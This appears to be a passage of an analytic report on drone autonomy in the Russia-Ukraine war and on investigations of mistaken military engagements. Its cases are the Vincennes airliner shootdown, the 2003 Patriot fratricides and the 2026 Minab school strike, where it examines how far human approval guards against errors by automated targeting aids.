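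Letting people at lower levels make decisions requires the least new equipment. As with mission command in general, it makes coordination harder. A crew acting alone may strike a target that another crew has already hit, or fire on friendly drones. People also have to be willing to use their authority. The Russian units that halted in February 2026 may have been waiting for more information, as a few of the company commanders did in Shattuck and Woods's experiment.

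The Ukrainian and Russian outages were too different to show that Ukraine delegates better. Ukrainian crews kept flying in July 2025, but they had lost a service for only one evening, and many of their drones used other links. Russian units stopped moving seven months later, after losing their service for good while under attack, and the report that they halted comes from a Ukrainian officer. Better radios or better-trained crews could also explain the contrast. Interviews may give too favourable a picture, because crews who coped are more likely to give them than crews who were killed.

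A fairer test would compare brigades in the same army, during the same outage, that have similar equipment but delegate decisions differently. Both armies probably have the records to do this and good reasons not to publish them.

### How autonomous the drones are by late 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side had used AI-driven drones on the battlefield at scale. Drones with machine vision could stay locked on a target but still needed a person to choose it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* had reached a similar conclusion in March. It defined autonomy more strictly, as the ability to pursue goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw," and both armies turned to drones controlled by cable instead.

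Russia was already reportedly launching, in test groups of two to six, 30 to 50 drones a day that found and selected targets and could strike them without an operator's approval. Ukraine had tested a larger drone that carried two small attack drones and could reportedly find and strike targets by itself up to 300 kilometres away. The Institute for the Study of War treated both as tests whose effectiveness was unclear.

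Since then, individual functions have spread much faster than full autonomy. By about the end of 2025, last-mile targeting was fairly standard on small attack drones. Both sides have fielded drones that can lock on to and pursue a target, and Ukrainian drones can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Telling targets apart was harder. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The Kyiv Independent that software could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One reason was that most of Ukraine's footage came from cheap analogue cameras.

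Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs can now reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator. Analysts suspect that Russia has been flying jet drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

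"Autonomous guidance", however, can mean either flying to a fixed target, such as a city, without satellite navigation or deciding which vehicle on a road to hit. The first is much easier. Evidence that some designs can select targets doesn't show how many of them Russia uses or how often it lets them choose. Ukrainian sources have an interest in stressing the danger while their government is asking for air defences, and Bondar suspects that much of the talk about AI in Ukraine's own drones is marketing.

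The forces' actions are better evidence than their own or their suppliers' claims. If most of Ukraine's longer-range strike drones could find moving targets alone, commanders would not have cancelled missions in October and November 2026 because of a limit on the drones' satellite link, and the National Guard would not have put up with cable on 70% of its drones. The June 2025 finding therefore still seems broadly right for Ukraine, with more exceptions than before. It is less certain for Russia, which lost Starlink in February and has since had a stronger reason to build drones that need no operator.

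## Investigations of wrong engagement decisions

Armed forces rarely publish what went wrong with a strike while the war continues, so the most detailed accounts of people and machines misjudging a target come from outside Ukraine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and investigators could check witnesses against the ship's data tapes. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the Pentagon has not released its findings.

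### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The *Vincennes* was below the flight's route, firing at Iranian speedboats. About seven minutes after the ship's radar picked up the aircraft, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

The main account of how the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. When Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, he had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes. In that time a gun jammed, and the ship turned so hard that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just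 moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the crew had received intelligence warnings of trouble over the holiday weekend, and the aircraft was heading for the ship without answering its warnings.

The usual summary of the case is that the crew ignored correct information from the machine. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported an early version, based on leaks, in which overwrought sailors misread good radar data. Kahn and colleagues go further and cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

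### What Aegis displayed

The tapes from USS Vincennes show that its Aegis system recorded Iran Air Flight 655 climbing steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, while Captain Rogers heard that it was descending. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of information.

Aegis could not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft." The aircraft's first label came from standing orders, which told ships to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy."

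The best electronic clue was the aircraft's transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. Flight 655's transponder sent a code in Mode III, which airliners use. Military aircraft can also use Mode III, and Iranian ones had, so the code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one.

Another of the ship's instruments seemed to show that the airliner was a fighter. An operator selected the airliner as it took off and saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. But the instrument picked up replies from an area that the operator had to move by hand, and that area stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The code most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground there, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather.

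The operator announced a possible F-14, and another crew member then added "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large shared screen. Anyone who looked at the screen after that saw the crew's conclusion alongside the radar data.

The large screens could not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a smaller display, remember it and compare it with a later reading. Crowe suggested adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens, which would have spared the crew this comparison.

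The common summary is right about altitude but wrong about identification. The crew failed to check one correct reading and trusted another that belonged to a different aircraft. The machine gave them no advice to reject, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

Investigators could reconstruct from the tapes what many operators had done at their consoles, but not what Captain Rogers, his tactical action officer or his main adviser on air threats had done. Nobody can establish exactly what these three, the most important people involved, had called up on their displays.

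### How a climbing aircraft came to be "descending"

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began calling out its range and altitude at every gap in the conversation on the internal circuit. The reports of falling altitude started 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Three other crew members supported these reports, but Crowe noted that they may not have concluded independently that the aircraft was descending.

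Fogarty's medical advisers attributed the error to stress and "scenario fulfillment," in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort the data to fit it. In the data/frame model, this would be an extreme case of preserving a frame. The report also offers a simpler possibility, that the petty officer called out ranges, which really were falling, and others mistook them for altitudes.

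Cox (2018), who directed the Navy's history office, gives a third explanation in *The Fog of War*. He writes that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and was told "descending, speed 450 knots." The ships' shared data system had by then changed the airliner's number to 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman, so the answer was correct for the jet.

Fogarty had concluded that the data link did not mix up tracks, because the airliner never shared its number with another aircraft during the period of interest. But a person could still have used an old number. The report's timeline records an operator briefly calling up track 4474 a minute or two before the launch, when that aircraft was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 or 450 knots, although the airliner was flying at about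 385. This fits Cox's explanation quite well but doesn't prove it, because the timeline does not record Rogers's question.

Investigators can't settle the matter from witnesses' memories. One witness recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. According to Fogarty, it was at that height about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell.

### Who could have stopped it

Captain Rogers's air adviser was probably best placed to catch the error. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that a glance at the display in front of the adviser would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers had given the job to the officer he trusted most, who in turn trusted the people making the reports.

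A second officer watched the aircraft climb and told Rogers it was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. The crew also had a list of airline flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. Cox adds that a sailor who checked the schedule overlooked the flight, partly because of the dark room and a difference in time zones.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft with a less advanced radar. Its captain saw it climbing, noticed that it gave off no fighter radar signals, and judged that it was not a threat. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had a better picture. The two ships were in contact throughout, so he could have sent the *Vincennes* the judgement it was missing.

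Rogers also consulted a superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, at a headquarters in Bahrain. Less agreed that the ship could fire if warnings failed, but he had no working data link to check the report of an F-14, so his approval relied on the same mistaken identification.

The pilot might have turned away if he had heard the warnings and known they were for him. They went out on distress frequencies, which a busy airline pilot talking to air traffic control was probably not monitoring. American ships in the Gulf each had only one radio for the civilian band, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour or more. Most of the warnings also identified the aircraft only by its position, course and speed, so a pilot who heard one might not have known it was meant for him.

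Reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the mistaken report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that correct altitude information would have changed the decision, because many other uncertainties remained and there was little time.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot cases are better examples of people accepting a machine's error. On 23 March 2003 a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report.

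According to the British inquiry, a symbol on the battery's screen marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, probably because of a power failure aboard the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

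The inquiry found several reasons why the crew had so little to set against the symbol:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the threat that Iraq actually posed, and a descending Tornado met them.
- Training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

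According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But a crew that believes a missile is seconds away has a strong reason not to wait.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that the battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that was probably not there. An officer at the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready," intending the crew to prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready let them fire without an order to shoot.

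The Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses. The transponder system for telling friend from foe worked badly, as earlier exercises had shown. Different parts of the air defence force did not share and match their radar tracks well enough, which could leave a battery largely on its own. The Patriot's procedures were mostly automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That made sense against a barrage of missiles, because people would be too slow to respond. But Iraq mostly fired one missile at a time, which left more room for human judgement. The board recommended giving operators more control.

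It also described how rare the failures were. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights while about 60 Patriot units monitored the airspace, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights. But the Patriots had only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles to engage, so about one in six of the targets they destroyed was friendly. Iraq is not known to have fired any anti-radiation missiles. If it fired none, every warning of one was false, however rarely the software gave it.

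An operator could not have learned from the symbol that such a missile was very unlikely in this war. Someone had to tell the crew or build that information into the software.

### What is established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission that reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Several news organisations have quoted US officials confirming that American forces carried out the strike.

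The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the strike on a school in Iran by 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. By 19 June it was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called on 13 July for the findings to be released.

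The public therefore knows about the causes from the press, mainly from a September Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, shows how such reporting can be exaggerated when retold. Its headline mentions only AI, but its text lists over-reliance on AI as one contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. O'Connor's summary of the press reports also mentions ignored warnings.

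These explanations are plausible and broadly agree, but several of the articles repeat Bloomberg's, so the number of articles adds little support. The *Vincennes* case is another reason for caution, because the early official account was wrong in the Navy's favour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how Crowe first announced that the airliner had been diving outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Officials who talk to reporters about Minab may also have reasons to stress some causes over others.

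### Maven's part in the strike

American forces used the Maven Smart System, which the Army and NATO had tried in exercises, throughout the opening attack. According to O'Connor, it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first figure is an average of one target every 86 seconds. It doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people work at once and may have prepared some targets long before.

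Maven's role in choosing the school is much less clear. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site. "Recommended" could mean that image recognition marked the building as military, that software ranked a target already on a list, or that software passed along an old record without evaluating it. The first would be a misidentification. A better image-recognition model would make no difference in the third case.

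The companies' statements don't settle whether their software contributed to the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That could be true in a narrow sense even if the system contributed, because software that correctly delivers an old record is working as designed. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and only the military is likely to have the full records.

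EconoTimes reports that the retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final call. He is probably right, but he is an outsider, and his belief doesn't settle what that human saw. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that operators have very little time to review the material behind each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error.

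Suppose that five sites on a list of 1,000 targets are no longer military, but their records are out of date. Reviewers who read only the file on the screen will approve all five, even if they have an hour for each. Reviewers who also look at a recent image, and recognise the change four times out of five, will on average approve only one. If that check takes ten minutes per target, the whole list needs about 167 hours of work, or 21 people for an eight-hour shift. That many people are hard to find in the middle of a battle, but not before an attack whose date the attacker chooses.

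It is unclear whether the planners had a recent image of the school, or who received the reported warnings. Answers to these questions would explain more about the strike than a general judgment on whether people relied too much on AI.

### Whether another approval would have helped

| Case | What the machine showed | What people believed | What they lacked | Who might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
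| *Vincennes* | A climbing aircraft, and a military code from elsewhere | An F-14 was diving at the ship | The altitude trend on the main screens, and the view from the *Sides* | The air adviser, the captain of the *Sides* or Rogers |
| Patriot and Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | The battery was under attack | A transponder reply and the wider air picture | The battery crew, by waiting |
| Patriot and F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | An attack was coming | Confirmation that the missile existed | The battalion, by keeping the launchers out of automatic mode |
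| Minab | Reportedly, a recommended target based on old data | Presumably, that the site was military | Up-to-date information about the building | Reviewers and commanders, whose actions are not public |

People were already part of the decision in at least the first three cases. On the *Vincennes*, both Rogers and an admiral approved the shot. A third approval from someone who had heard only "inbound F-14" would have added little but delay. Assigning one person to read the altitude twice before firing, or checking with the crew of the *Sides*, might have helped.

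In the Tornado case, requiring approval from a headquarters with the full air picture might well have prevented the shot. But the battery had no direct link to one, and a request through a neighbour could easily have used up the minute available. If the rule had been to hold fire unless a reply came, the crew would have spared the Tornado, but if the target had been a real missile, it would have hit them. A separate decision to fire looks most useful in the F/A-18 case, because the people involved seem to have thought they still had that decision to make.

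An approval step apparently existed at Minab. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The Minab case seems to support their view if the approver saw only the old data. Requiring approvers to open an image marked with its date, or explain why none is available, would give them something to check.

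Extra caution can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. Rogers knew about the attack, and the Navy had since rewritten its rules to make clear that captains need not wait for the first shot. A school building, by contrast, can't attack anyone, so taking a second look usually causes only a delay.

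### Hindsight and the decisions nobody investigates

Readers of these cases know how they ended, which makes the decisive clue stand out, an effect called hindsight bias. *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports experiments in which people read about historical events. Those who learned the outcome rated it as more likely than others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it.

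Knowing the outcome also changes how experts judge the people involved. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to assess 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, but the cases were otherwise identical. The share who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

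Investigators can reduce the problem by reconstructing what each person knew at each moment, as Fogarty did in his timeline. They may also be too lenient. Fogarty worked for the command whose operation he was investigating, and found no negligence. Cox reports that the first public version of Fogarty's report did not mention that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters. Cox also reports that some other officers on the scene blamed Rogers's aggressiveness.

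A larger problem is that investigators study mistaken attacks but seldom study cases where crews correctly held fire. Without that comparison, they can mistake a common condition for a cause. If crews were short of time in nine out of ten mistaken attacks, but also in nine out of ten cases where they correctly held fire, time pressure does not distinguish the two groups. The same reasoning applies to stress, bad links and trust in automation.

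According to Fogarty's report, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so a crew that had just challenged an aircraft out of Bandar Abbas had some reason to think it was military. The report mentions no missile launches after any of those challenges. Silence or a worrying course was evidently not enough to make most captains fire.

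The *Sides* is the closest available comparison, because its crew watched the same aircraft during the same minutes and judged it correctly. But its captain was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, which may explain his calm as much as his judgement does.

Armed forces could collect better evidence by keeping the data from engagements that commanders called off and from a random sample of routine ones. Aviation investigators already learn from near misses in this way. For a system like Maven, armed forces would record how often reviewers removed a target, why they doubted it, and how old the data was. Investigators could then compare the wrong targets that reviewers caught with the ones they missed.
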